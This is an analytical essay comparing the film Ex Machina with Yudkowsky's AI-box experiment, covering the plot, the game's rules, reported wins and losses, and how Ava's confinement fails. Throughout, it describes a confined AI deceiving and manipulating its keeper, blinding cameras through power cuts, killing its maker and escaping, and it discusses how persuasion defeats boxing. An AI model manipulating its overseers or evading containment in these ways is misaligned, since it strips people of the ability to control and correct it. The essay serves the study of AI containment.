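# Ex Machina and the AI-Box Thought Experiment

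## The film and the thought experiment in brief

*Ex Machina* is a British science fiction film about a robot, Ava, who persuades a man to help her escape the apartment where her maker keeps her. Alex Garland, an English writer whose earlier screenplays include *28 Days Later* and *Sunshine*, wrote the film, which was also the first he directed. Domhnall Gleeson plays Caleb Smith, a young programmer, Oscar Isaac plays Nathan Bateman, the head of the company where Caleb works, and Alicia Vikander plays Ava. The film premiered at BFI Southbank in London on 16 December 2014. Universal released it in the United Kingdom on 21 January 2015, and A24 released it in the United States on 10 April 2015. Its year therefore varies by source, with the British Council listing it under 2014 and A24's *Ex Machina* page giving 2015.

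The thought experiment predates the film. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was debating people who thought engineers could safely build a machine cleverer than any human if they confined it to a computer with no way to act on the world. Yudkowsky argued that such a machine would persuade someone to release it. To test this, he arranged what he called the AI-box experiment, private text conversations in which he played the machine and a sceptic played the person who could release it.

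### The plot

Caleb, who is twenty-six, writes code for Blue Book, a search engine that handles almost all of the world's internet searches. He wins a staff competition whose prize is a week with Nathan, the founder, at his remote house. The helicopter flies over Nathan's land for two hours to get near it. A machine at the entrance issues Caleb a keycard that opens only some of the doors. Nathan presents this as a kindness, because a guest never has to wonder where he is allowed to go. Caleb's bedroom is underground and has no windows. Nathan explains that the building is a research facility, but he won't discuss the research until Caleb signs a non-disclosure agreement that allows regular audits of his data.

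Nathan has built an AI named Ava, and he wants Caleb to be the examiner in a Turing test. In a Turing test, a person converses with a computer without seeing it, and the computer passes if the person cannot tell that it is a computer. After his first meeting with Ava, Caleb points out that the examiner is not supposed to see the machine. Nathan replies that she would easily pass that version. He wants to show Caleb that she is a robot and then find out whether Caleb still feels that she is conscious.

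Ava has a woman's face and hands on a body of mesh and visible machinery. She has never been outside her apartment. Caleb talks to her through a glass wall in numbered sessions, while Nathan watches on closed-circuit cameras. The first session is mostly small talk about how people learn language, and at the end she asks whether he will come back. That night the power fails and every door in the building locks until the generator recovers. Nathan says this is a security measure, because otherwise anyone could open the building by cutting the power.

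In the second session Ava complains that she learns nothing about Caleb while he learns about her, so he talks about himself. He is single and has no siblings, and his parents died in a car crash when he was fifteen. The power fails again and the cameras go dead. While they are off, Ava tells him that Nathan is not his friend and that he should believe nothing Nathan says. When the lights return, she is talking about books. That evening Nathan asks what happened during the power cut, and Caleb lies for Ava for the first time, saying that nothing did.

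In the third session, Ava puts on clothes that cover her machinery, tells Caleb she would like to go on a date with him to a busy traffic intersection, and asks whether he is attracted to her, as his expressions suggest. Caleb asks Nathan whether he programmed her to flirt, and Nathan assures him that she is not pretending. In the fourth session, Caleb tells Ava that he has come to test whether she is conscious. During another power cut, she tells him in return that she causes the cuts by reversing the current through the plates that charge her batteries. In the fifth session, she asks what will happen to her if she fails, and why anyone should be able to switch her off when nobody can do that to him.

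Nathan tells Caleb that Ava is one version in a series, and that to make the next one he will extract her mind, add new routines and partly format it. This will erase her memories, though her body will be kept. Caleb regards this as killing her. He gets Nathan drunk, takes his keycard and searches his computer. There he finds recordings of earlier robots, all built as women, one of whom repeatedly asks why Nathan won't let her out. Kyoko (Sonoya Mizuno), a silent servant who according to Nathan speaks no English, then peels back her skin to show Caleb that she is a robot too. Shaken, Caleb cuts open his own arm to check that he is human.

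At the sixth session, Caleb waits for Ava to cut the power and tells her what Nathan intends. She begs him to help. He says they will leave that night. He will get Nathan drunk again, reprogram the locks and leave him shut inside, and Ava only has to trigger a power failure at ten o'clock. But Nathan has hidden a battery-powered camera in her room, and he plays the recording back to Caleb. Nathan says that Caleb was the real test. He had studied Caleb's internet searches and picked him as a decent young man with no family and no girlfriend. He describes Ava as a rat in a maze whose only way out was to use Caleb, and he takes her success as proof that she is a true AI.

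The power fails at ten o'clock, and Nathan, who has stayed sober, assumes that the plan has failed. In Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*, a transcript of the dialogue, Caleb answers that he had guessed Nathan was watching during the power cuts. He had therefore changed the system the day before, while Nathan was drunk, so that the doors would open when the power failed. It is easy to miss on a first viewing that Caleb arranged Ava's release before the conversation in which she begged him for it.

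Nathan knocks Caleb unconscious, goes after Ava and orders her back to her room. She asks whether he will ever let her out if she goes. He says yes, and she attacks him. He breaks off her left forearm, and Kyoko stabs him in the back. He strikes Kyoko down, and Ava takes the knife and kills him. She finds Caleb and asks him to stay where he is, then repairs herself with parts and skin from the older robots until she looks entirely human. She ignores Caleb's shouts, lets herself out with Nathan's keycard and leaves Caleb locked in the building, where he had meant to lock Nathan. The helicopter that was to take Caleb home takes her instead, and the film closes with her in a crowd at a city intersection.

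The film leaves open whether Ava ever liked Caleb. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ex Machina* entry treats him as her dupe, which fits the ending, but she never explains herself. Only Nathan says outright that she might have been pretending, and he had told Caleb the opposite a few days earlier.

### The 2002 dialogue

Yudkowsky (2002) laid out his dispute as a short conversation between two unnamed speakers. It appeared in *AI-Box Experiments*, a message he sent on 6 July to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. He began by asking readers whether the conversation sounded familiar, so he evidently thought they had all had this argument before. The same conversation opens the web page where he published his suggested rules for the experiment.

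The first speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware that cannot affect the outside world except through one communications channel to the original programmers. It would stay there until they were convinced that it was safe. The second speaker grants that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but argues that a "transhuman" AI would just convince the programmers to release it. Because "humans are not secure," no amount of security on the box would help.

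The first speaker cannot see how talk alone could make him release an AI he did not want to release. The second speaker replies that the AI would make him want to, since an AI that thought both faster and better than people could probably take control of someone's mind through text alone. The first speaker says there is no chance of this, because he could always say no and cannot imagine anything that would change that. The second speaker then proposes a test. They will meet in a private chat channel for at least two hours, with the second speaker playing the AI and the first playing its keeper, and the second speaker will pay ten dollars if he fails to get out. Yudkowsky had already played this game twice when he posted the message, and he wrote in a later essay, *shut up and do the impossible*, that he won the first game.

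The sealed hardware in the proposal is meant to be temporary. The programmers keep the AI in until they are convinced that it is safe, so somebody has to talk to it, judge whether it is safe and be free to act on that judgement. The first speaker's own plan therefore lets the AI out if it convinces the programmers, which works equally well for an AI that is safe and for one that is good at seeming safe. A box that nobody could ever open would not have this weakness, but it would still have the channel, and a programmer who followed the AI's advice could act for it outside the box.

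### Boxing and its alternatives

*Boxing*, or containment, means constructing a powerful AI system's environment so as to minimise its interaction with the outside world, as defined on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In practice, this means isolated hardware and a few communication channels that people monitor. The *gatekeeper* is the person who can decide whether the confined AI goes free. *Transhuman AI* is Yudkowsky's term from 2002 for an AI that thinks faster and better than any human; later writers mostly say "superintelligence".

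That later word became common largely because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year the film was first screened. Bostrom asks how the developers of a very capable AI could get it to do what they want. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, compares this to the ordinary difficulty of getting an employee to do what an employer wants. Bostrom thinks watching the system's behavior is not enough, because a clever system with bad aims has good reason to behave well while people are deciding whether to trust it.

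Two families of methods remain. *Capability control* limits what the AI can do. The EA Forum's *Capability control method* entry puts boxing in this family, along with incentives for good conduct, stunting (deliberately restricting the system's abilities or information) and tripwires, which shut the system down when it shows signs of danger. *Motivation selection* tries to influence what the AI wants, so that it would do no harm even if it were free. The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* entry lists four ways to do this, including writing out the AI's goals directly and giving it only modest goals. According to an article on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies site, Bostrom thinks developers must have a method of either kind in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain.

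The two speakers in the 2002 exchange argue only about capability control, and neither asks what the AI wants. The second speaker assumes only that it wants to get out. That is enough for his argument, because a friendly AI and a hostile one would both benefit from arguing persuasively for their release. What the AI would do once free is a separate question, and it is the reason people care about the box.

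### The likeness

In both the dialogue and the film, a confined artificial mind gets free by talking to a human who can let it out. Caleb shares the first speaker's confidence. He arrives as the examiner, well read in the theory. He suspects early on that Nathan may have built Ava to cloud his judgement, but his suspicion does not protect him.

Beyond that outline, the closeness of the match is harder to judge. Yudkowsky's AI has only text, whereas Ava has a face and a maker who chose her visitor for his loneliness. The keeper in the dialogue knows that he is guarding something and has resolved not to let it out. Caleb thinks he is judging whether Ava has a mind, and Nathan never asks him during the week whether she is safe. Nathan is the one guarding Ava, and he wanted her to try to escape.

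Garland could have taken the idea from Yudkowsky, since the message and the web page had been public for more than a decade when the film appeared. But he could also have arrived at the plot on his own, starting from a robot in a locked room and a young man outside it, because stories about prisoners who charm their visitors are much older than the internet.

People who doubt that boxing would work can use the film as a vivid illustration of how it might fail, but the film doesn't prove that it would. Ava escapes because Garland wrote it that way, and he could have had Caleb tell Nathan about her warning and go home at the end of the week. Yudkowsky's opponents in the AI-box experiments were at least free to refuse to let the AI out.

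## The AI-box experiment: its rules, its games and what they show

### Vinge's prisoner

Doubts about boxing predate Yudkowsky's first game by at least nine years. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, raised them in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a March 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that people would create an intelligence greater than their own within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He also answered Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that such minds were coming and posed a threat, but he thought people could confine them with rules or physical barriers, examine their output and use it safely.

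Vinge thought physical confinement was hopeless. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes with only a limited data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, he argued, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about thirty-two seconds for the masters, so the prisoner would have a couple of years to plan while one of them read a one-page memo.

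The prisoner's only advantage in this example is speed. Vinge called such a mind weakly superhuman, and he suspected that a mind better than ours, and not merely faster, would be far stranger. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. The masters in his example therefore faced the easier of the two opponents. He also rejected Drexler's other method, building rules into the machine's mind, because he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

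In Vinge's example, the masters follow their captive's advice and unintentionally set the captive free. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, by contrast, the keeper knowingly lets the AI out, and the rules of the AI-box experiment count only a knowing release as an escape.

### The 2002 protocol

Yudkowsky wrote his rules after playing the two games of 2002, as a guide for anyone who wanted to try the experiment. For those games, he and his opponents had agreed only that the conversation would be secret and would last at least two hours. He says that in both games he had voluntarily kept to what became the AI player's half of the rules, and that he wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's half.

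Yudkowsky's claim is surprising because the AI player can use only text, with no face or tone of voice. Allowing anything richer than text would have tested a weaker claim.

The gatekeeper has to keep talking for at least two hours, because otherwise he could win by leaving. He can't turn away from the screen and listen to music, and he can't arrange to destroy the AI's hardware the moment it argues for its freedom. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a reply to the mailing list two days after his announcement, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that the gatekeeper only has to listen for two hours, but the game continues if he is willing to go on.

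The gatekeeper can't stall, either, by asking for things that the person playing the AI couldn't supply. If he demands a cure for cancer, the AI player may say that the AI has provided one, and both players then treat the cure as real. If he wants a week to think, the AI player can skip ahead a week. The AI player also decides what the gatekeeper finds when he tests the AI's inventions or reads its source code, on the theory that an advanced enough AI could rewrite its code or disguise its thoughts. This gives the AI player enormous power inside the fiction, but the gatekeeper is free to disregard all of it, and can refuse to release the AI even after accepting that the cure works.

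Within the story, the AI player may lie, threaten and manipulate, since a real AI might. He can promise the gatekeeper anything in character, but he can't offer him a real hundred dollars or hire real thugs to frighten him. If he could pay for the AI's release, a win might show only that the gatekeeper wanted the money. The only real money involved is the handicap, which the AI player pays if the AI is still in the box at the end.

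Release also has to be deliberate. The AI player does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release in answer to another question. The player also does not win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a nanotechnology factory or gives the AI a restricted internet connection, although Yudkowsky grants that a real AI could obviously escape by such means. The protocol therefore excludes the kind of escape Vinge worried about. This makes the AI player's job harder, and it makes a gatekeeper's win poor evidence that the box would have contained a real AI.

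There is one gatekeeper, and he has both the power and the right to let the AI out. Caleb would not qualify, because he has to go behind Nathan's back. Yudkowsky remarks that a real AI might persuade a night janitor with a phone, but the dispute was not about lax security. The gatekeeper may ask the AI to respond to advice from imaginary friends, but he may not hide behind a committee, real or simulated. This rule suits an opponent who claimed that he himself could resist the AI, but it also rules out what looks like the easiest safeguard for a real laboratory, which is to have a committee decide. Yudkowsky listed several committee versions as possible variants, but said he didn't have time for them and anyone who wanted to try them would have to do so without him. In a message that Yudkowsky answered on the list, Anders Sandberg suggested a face-to-face version with a committee and an audience.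 He worried that his own gaming group might make it too easy, since they had just accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation.

The gatekeeper has one very strong defence against all this. He may refuse for any reason or none, and he may drop out of character to do it. He also has the final say on what the rules mean. Yudkowsky pointed to this authority when Michael Wiik, another member of the list, called the experiment ridiculous because the AI player might lie about keeping to the protocol. The gatekeeper himself has to write in and say that he let the AI out.

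Finally, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. This spares them embarrassment over the AI player's trickery or the gatekeeper's stubbornness. But Yudkowsky's main reason, which he gave to a list member who asked for the transcripts, was that people would look them over and say they would not have been convinced. If they don't know what happened to the gatekeeper, they will find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them. He added, presumably as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password".

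Yudkowsky does not claim that the game is balanced. He says that the players are trying to settle a disputed question, and that "one side has no chance of winning" is a legitimate answer. At the time, he would play only against people who actually proposed to box a transhuman AI and who said they could not imagine how it might persuade them.

### The games

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 with a handicap of $10, and David McFadzean played it in July with a handicap of $20. Both let the AI out. McFadzean knew Russell had lost but thought this proved nothing. He told Yudkowsky that he couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say to get him to release it. His game lasted about four hours by Yudkowsky's estimate, so he kept listening for roughly two hours after he could have ended it and collected the $20.

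Many people who heard about this refused to believe it. *shut up and do the impossible* quotes a forum user who pointed out that he could type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. All Yudkowsky has revealed about his method is that there was no clever trick and he "just did it the hard way".

The same essay describes three later games, which ended Yudkowsky's perfect record. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. He thought they were more curious than convinced, so playing them went against his policy, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it, then won the first game and lost the next two. He stopped after that, and wrote that he disliked the person he became when he started to lose and that the losses wrecked him for that day and the next.

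Under the 2002 handicap, a gatekeeper gained ten or twenty dollars for holding out, whereas in the later games a gatekeeper lost thousands for giving in. The one who gave in has since written that he set out to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods, and that he would not expect Yudkowsky to beat anyone with a real reason to win.

Others took up the game, and the best documented of them is a player who goes by Tuxedage. After losing as the AI player in January 2013, Tuxedage claimed that winning was "ridiculously easy" and then felt obliged to back this up. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as gatekeeper, against Fjoelsvider, and one as AI player, against SoundLogic. Yudkowsky's protocol lets a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without considering it, or browse Facebook during the game. Tuxedage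 banned both for the game against SoundLogic.

Tuxedage planned the arguments in advance and recommends a script, because there is no time to think during play. A human playing the AI cannot think a million times faster than the gatekeeper, but he can do much of his thinking beforehand. The rest of Tuxedage's advice concerns emotion more than logic.

SoundLogic's comments after the game are as informative as the result. Asked whether releasing the AI still seemed right, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought it did not. But the decision had lasted quite a while, and SoundLogic likened it to a phase, which would be long enough for a gatekeeper to release a real AI.

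In response, readers offered Tuxedage so much money to play again that the price rose to $300 a game, plus $450 for a win. One of them, Alexei, wrote that it was "not that hard to say no", and he later played and won. Tuxedage blamed the loss partly on misreading Alexei's personality and partly on a lack of time, since Alexei had to leave as soon as the two hours were up. Tuxedage lost another game that September and won two more before the end of the year, for a total of three wins and three losses as the AI player.

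*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a more recent game, between Datawitch and a housemate called Ra. They typed to each other from separate rooms on Discord, a chat service. They put up no money and did not announce the game publicly beforehand, though Datawitch told a few friends. Datawitch had expected to win easily, since the rules allow a gatekeeper to ignore even a flawless argument. The game lasted about four hours, and by the end Datawitch felt like someone who had "run a social marathon". Datawitch released the AI, then lay face down on the desk until Ra knocked on the door.

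Datawitch was not quite the opponent Yudkowsky had in mind, because Datawitch already believed that a real superintelligence could talk its way out and doubted only that a person of roughly equal ability could. Datawitch also wrote that winning the game would have been little evidence of being able to resist a real superintelligence.

Nobody has a complete list of the games. Tuxedage wrote that only two people had ever won as the AI, but someone soon posted a correction with a link to another victory. A reader, who warned of an "extremely fallible memory", recalled a series of games in which a single AI player persuaded every gatekeeper except a fundamentalist Christian, who thought artificial intelligence was immoral and would not discuss the matter past a certain point. If the memory is accurate, the AI player did better than Yudkowsky. Another reader traced it to a July 2002 message on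 the SL4 mailing list. *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, cites the same message as a second player's success.

### What five games can establish

Yudkowsky won three games out of five, which is too few games to estimate his chance of winning precisely. If every game had the same fixed chance of ending in a release and no game affected another, the exact 95% interval for that chance runs from about 15% to about 95%. The interval excludes chances that would make his record very unlikely. At 15%, he would win three or more games out of five about one time in forty, and at 95%, he would win three or fewer about equally rarely.

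| Games | Wins for the AI player | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, all games | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| Yudkowsky, for $10 or $20 | 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |
| Yudkowsky, for thousands of dollars | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| Tuxedage as AI player, 2013 | 3 of 6 | 12% to 88% |

Yudkowsky may have become less able to win once real money was involved, as the second and third rows suggest, but five games are too few to show it. Three wins can fall among five games in ten ways, and three of those include both low-stakes games. So even if the stakes made no difference, a record of three wins in five would include both low-stakes games 30% of the time.

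If the reports are true, the record rules out very small chances of release. If a gatekeeper of this kind gave in only one time in a hundred, a set of five games would produce three or more releases about once in a hundred thousand attempts. Yudkowsky can't claim more than this from the arithmetic, but it is still a useful result, because many people would have guessed a figure well below one in a hundred.

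The intervals also understate the uncertainty. The calculation assumes that Yudkowsky had settled on five games in advance, but he stopped playing because he was losing. His gatekeepers were acquaintances from a mailing list and people with thousands of dollars to spare, not a random sample. The published record of other people's games probably over-represents AI wins as well, because a gatekeeper who says no for two hours has little to write about. One commenter on Datawitch's account had won as gatekeeper, never reported it, and wondered how many others had done the same. Tuxedage thinks gatekeepers should win by default and calls any exception "a statistical anomaly", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that winning as the AI is ridiculously easy.

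Yudkowsky says that although he sometimes calls the game an experiment, its results are "strictly anecdotal evidence". He leaves readers to decide whether that is better than no evidence.

### Objections and replies

How much the objections matter depends on which claim the games are used to support. A single honest release by a gatekeeper as sure of himself as the first speaker in the 2002 dialogue is enough to show that such certainty can be misplaced. The games can't show that most gatekeepers would give in, or that boxing would fail in a real laboratory, and most of the objections are to these larger claims.

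Secrecy is the exception, because it threatens the small claim too. Without a transcript, outsiders can't rule out a private arrangement between the players. A commenter on Datawitch's account suggested that the AI player might have bribed the gatekeeper, or that the gatekeeper might have agreed to report a release to make people take the danger of AI more seriously. In either case, the AI player would not have talked his way out of the box. The protocol forbids real-world inducements, and Yudkowsky says that he bribed nobody and did not violate the spirit of the experiment, but he would say that whether or not it was true.

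Yudkowsky's reason for secrecy is nevertheless a good one, and a later game supports it. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) includes the log of a game that the AI player won. The top-rated comment says that a person worried about an unfriendly AI would never have done what this gatekeeper did, which is almost word for word the reaction Yudkowsky had predicted thirteen years earlier. But the same commenter found the log very convincing about what would happen with a real boxed AI, so publishing it persuaded at least one reader who might not have been persuaded if it had stayed secret.

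Privacy also affects how people play. Datawitch said things to Ra that were unfit to post and thinks the conversation would have gone differently in public. A gatekeeper who expects an audience has a strong motive to avoid being remembered as someone who was talked into letting the AI out.

The commenter who raised the two possibilities proposed an obvious compromise, in which a trusted third person reads the log and answers a few questions about it, such as whether any bribery took place. Something close to this happened in Tuxedage's game against SoundLogic, when a reader of the logs confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Yudkowsky could easily have done the same in 2002, but he did not, so his two most famous results rest on his word and that of his gatekeepers.

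Some critics are more troubled by the choice of players. Arepo (2011), in *AI in a box*, a forum discussion, observes that both of the original gatekeepers had thought it unlikely that they would let the AI out, which was why they were chosen. But they also argued about superintelligence by email, and people who do that may be unusually willing to follow a strange argument to its end. One of Tuxedage's readers suspected this too and thought the general public was, luckily, less prone to it. If the recollection about the SL4 games is right, the gatekeeper who held out was the one who refused to engage with the argument at all. This is a strong reason not to treat the results as a rate, though less so given that the people guarding a real system would be an AI company's staff, who would probably have more in common with Russell and McFadzean than with the public.

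Every gatekeeper also knew that nothing terrible would follow if he typed the words. Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the mailing list, raised this within days of the second game. He was impressed, but he asked what consequences the gatekeepers had imagined and why they had wanted to keep the AI in the box. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest Finney's remedy, which was to have third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand so that everyone could see how committed he was.

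Commenters on Datawitch's account offered to play gatekeeper for large sums. One offered to stake between $10,000 and $100,000 against a tenth of that amount, and predicted that nobody would accept. Another said that prisoners and guards play much the same game every day, and that the prisoners almost always lose.

This objection is difficult to answer from the games themselves, because the one gatekeeper known to have given in with thousands at risk had decided not to care about the money. The reply has to be that the first speaker claimed that no words could move him, not that he would hold out if the world depended on it. But anyone who wants to draw conclusions about a real box from the games needs to know how fear of the consequences would affect a gatekeeper, and the games provide almost no evidence about that.

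A human plays the part of a superior mind in the experiment, and Yudkowsky's defenders see this as the strength of the design. If a person can talk their way out of the box in an evening, a being that thinks faster and better should find it easier. Datawitch makes this argument and adds that a real keeper would have to hold out in eight-hour shifts, indefinitely, against an AI that might not need permission to leave. The argument seems right as far as skill at persuasion goes.

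But a human AI player also has some advantages that a boxed AI might not have. Ra lived with the gatekeeper, and Tuxedage advises against playing with friends, partly because an AI player who knows the gatekeeper can tailor the arguments. The AI player also decides the result of every test, whereas real engineers could run the tests themselves. They could also limit what the AI knows about its keepers, put several people in the room and end the conversation after ten minutes. Games between humans cannot show whether a superior mind would overcome these obstacles.

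The rules can also mislead in the other direction. One AI player lost after two hours and twenty minutes to an anonymous gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, saying that the law forbade one test, that a colleague had to approve another, and that everything would take three times as long as it should have. The AI player came away frustrated. By the end, though, the gatekeeper had given the AI access to the medical databases of five hundred American hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and had released nanobots the AI had designed into the atmosphere. The protocol counts this as a win for the gatekeeper, although by Vinge's standard the AI was already out.

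## What holds Ava, and who can release her

Nathan's experience is much like that of the gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy. None of his robots talks him into opening the door, but Ava still escapes from the building he set up to hold her. Her escape depends partly on the building and partly on who else can operate it.

### The confinement

Garland's screenplay describes Ava's rooms more fully than the film's dialogue does. A24 had put an undated draft online by October 2015, according to SimplyScripts' *The End of the Tour and Ex Machina for your consideration* (2015), a notice of scripts up for awards. The draft differs from the released film in small ways, but Ava's confinement works the same way.

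In the draft, Ava has an observation room and a private area behind semi-opaque glass. She can also see a small indoor garden, but another thick glass wall keeps her out of it. The visitor sits in a glass box inside the observation room, while Ava walks about outside the box. A review in Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, describes the glass as bulletproof and compares the effect to a zoo.

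Nathan needs the glass in case a robot uses force, and it works. One of the recordings in the draft shows an earlier robot, Jade, hitting the glass until both her arms break, without breaking it. Nathan didn't want the glass to prevent persuasion, and it doesn't, because Ava and her visitor can see and hear each other through it.

Ava's body is a further barrier. The Strange Horizons reviewer notes that Nathan made her much more delicate than one would expect a robot to be, presumably so that he could overpower her if she got past the glass. When they fight, he breaks her arm and is winning, but he hadn't prepared to face two robots at once, and Kyoko stabs him from behind.

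The keycards are weaker because they work for anyone who holds them. The console at the entrance greets Caleb by name and photographs his face, but the doors inside check only the card. Nathan's card also unlocks the computer that holds the door settings, so anyone who steals it can go where Nathan goes and change the rules for everybody else's card. Caleb uses it at the computer and gives it back. Ava later takes it from Nathan's body and walks out with it.

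Many of Nathan's other precautions are meant to protect his secrets from competitors and gossip, not to keep Ava in. The house telephone won't work with Caleb's card, because Nathan regards him as "kind of an unknown". The helicopter pilot isn't allowed near the building. Nathan even describes Kyoko's supposed lack of English as a firewall against leaks, since he can talk about trade secrets in front of her. But when the power starts to fail, Nathan tells Caleb that he can't call back the people who installed the generators, because there is too much classified material in the house. If he is telling the truth, he left a fault in Ava's prison unrepaired to protect his secrets.

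Cameras also cover both sides of the glass and send pictures to Nathan's study and, without sound, to the television in Caleb's bedroom. They need mains power, because the backup supply that runs the emergency lights doesn't run the cameras. Nathan had thought of power cuts only as a way for someone to open the doors, so the doors lock when the power fails. He doesn't seem to have considered that someone might want the doors shut and the cameras off, as Ava does when she has something to tell Caleb.

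Ava can have this whenever she likes by sending a surge through her charging plates, which she compares in the draft to a lightning strike. Nathan can't take the plates away, because without them she would run down. The sealed hardware in the 2002 dialogue would have needed electricity too, but the first speaker didn't count the power supply as a channel. Nathan makes the same mistake when he watches the conversations but overlooks the plate under her hand.

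Nathan may not overlook it for long. In one scene of the draft, he sees Ava touch the plate on one of his monitors just before the screens go black, then writes a note and sticks it to the wall. Garland doesn't reveal what Nathan wrote.

Still, for most of the week a power cut gives Ava only privacy, because the doors stay locked. This changes when Caleb rewrites the lockdown procedure, Nathan's strongest precaution, so that a power cut opens the doors. Ava can already cause power cuts, so Caleb doesn't need to keep the stolen card or be near her room when she leaves.

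Taken literally, the timing doesn't quite work. Caleb made the change before the sixth session, and Ava cuts the power during that session, so the doors should have opened then. Nobody mentions this in the dialogue printed by Scraps from the Loft. Perhaps Caleb set the change to start that evening, or perhaps Garland missed the problem. A similar puzzle arises at the end, when the power goes off again and Caleb is still stuck in the study.

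### Who has the right to open the door

Nathan built Ava, owns the house, and decides what will happen to her. He doesn't answer to anyone, and nobody outside appears to know that she exists. When an earlier robot keeps asking to leave, he tells her he won't let her out because she is very special. The programmers in the 2002 dialogue would have released their AI once they were convinced it was safe, but Nathan sets no condition that any of his robots could meet.

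Caleb's verdict doesn't affect her release either. On the last day he reports that Ava has passed, and Nathan congratulates him, but Nathan has already told him that he will build another model and that doing so will erase Ava's memories. Caleb tells Ava that it isn't up to him whether she is switched off, and when she asks why it is up to anyone, he can't defend Nathan's right to decide.

Caleb doesn't know that he is guarding anything. Nathan invited him to examine Ava, so he worries about what an examiner would. When he asks whether Nathan gave her sexuality as a diversion, he means that it might cloud his judgement of her intelligence, and it doesn't occur to him that it might help her get out. A gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment begins by resolving not to release the AI, but Caleb can't make that resolution because nobody has told him that Ava might try to get him to release her.

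Yudkowsky's protocol is precise enough to compare with the film rule by rule.

| | The 2002 protocol | *Ex Machina* | Does the film keep the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Text only, in a private chat | Speech, face, gestures and drawings through glass, plus the power supply | Breaks it |
| Duration | One conversation with an agreed minimum, usually two hours | Six conversations over about a week, with no minimum | Breaks it |
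| Number of keepers | One, who may not consult anyone | Caleb, with Nathan watching him | Breaks it |
| Authority | The keeper has both the power and the right to release the AI | Caleb steals the power and never has the right | Breaks it |
| Stakes | The AI player pays a small sum if the AI stays in | Ava's memories, and in the end Nathan's life | Breaks it |
| What the keeper knows | He knows the project well and knows that the AI wants to get out | Caleb believes he is running a Turing test | Breaks it |
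| Secrecy | The players announce the game beforehand and reveal only the outcome | Caleb may tell nobody anything, and Nathan secretly records him | Breaks it |
| What counts as release | The keeper knowingly chooses to let the AI out | Caleb knowingly changes the locks so that Ava can leave | Keeps it |

The film keeps only the last rule, but the 2002 argument was about that rule. Caleb knows he is freeing Ava and wants to do it. He doesn't open the door by accident or fall for a trick of wording. He is badly wrong about what she will do next, but the protocol allows the AI to lie about that.

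Most of the broken rules make Ava's task easier. She has a face, a week to work in, and a keeper who is off his guard. The stakes also help her. A gatekeeper in the game is supposed to imagine that releasing the AI could be a disaster, and nothing bad happens if he refuses. Caleb, by contrast, thinks that refusing will kill her and that the worst result of helping is an angry employer.

The difference in authority works against Ava, though. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper can release the AI by typing a sentence, and if he regrets it ten minutes later, the AI has still won. Caleb has to get his host drunk, steal from him and rewrite the security system, then act normally until the following evening. Ava therefore needs him to stay persuaded while she is out of the room, which none of the games tested.

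The film breaks the secrecy rule twice. Nathan records what Caleb believes is private, and Garland shows all of it to the audience. Viewers can decide that they would have held out where Caleb gave in, a reaction Yudkowsky kept his transcripts secret to avoid.

### The janitor and the guest

Caleb fits two cases that Yudkowsky left out of his main test. One is the night janitor with a phone. The other is a keeper who can physically free the AI but has no social right to do so. Yudkowsky listed this second case as a possible variant.

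Like the janitor, Caleb is in the building for some other purpose and has no say over what it contains. Nathan has guarded against the risk of the janitor's phone, since Caleb can't make calls from the house. But he hasn't thought hard enough about letting a programmer near his computer, even though his security runs on code and he later says that Caleb is "even pretty good" at coding. Once Caleb has used the card, he can free Ava, though he has no more right to do so than when he arrived.

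Another variant on Yudkowsky's list resembles the whole household. Several keepers can each free the AI, but they have the right to do so only if they all agree. The AI may speak secretly to any one of them, and that keeper may tell the others the truth about it or lie, as Caleb does. The match isn't exact, since Nathan doesn't need Caleb's agreement for anything. But the variant shows that when only one of two keepers talks to the AI, the other knows only what his colleague chooses to report. Nathan sees this problem and uses a hidden camera to address it.

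Nathan fits Yudkowsky's description of a gatekeeper better than anyone else in the film. He has the power and the right to release Ava, knows the project best, and made up his mind long ago. Ava tells him that she hates him, and he tears up her drawing. At the end she asks whether he will ever let her out, and he says yes. In the draft, she studies his expression and then runs at him, evidently because she has seen that he is lying. Under the 2002 rules, Ava never beats her gatekeeper, and she gets out only because someone else could reach the locks.

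As an argument, the film shows that a keeper's determination is not much use if someone else can also open the door. It doesn't show a determined keeper changing his mind, which the first speaker in the dialogue said could never happen to him.

### Nathan's hidden test

Nathan says the real test was whether Ava could get Caleb to help her escape. He calls her a mouse in a mousetrap in the draft script and a rat in a maze in the film. The maze suits his plan better because it has an exit, and somebody watches to see whether the rat reaches it.

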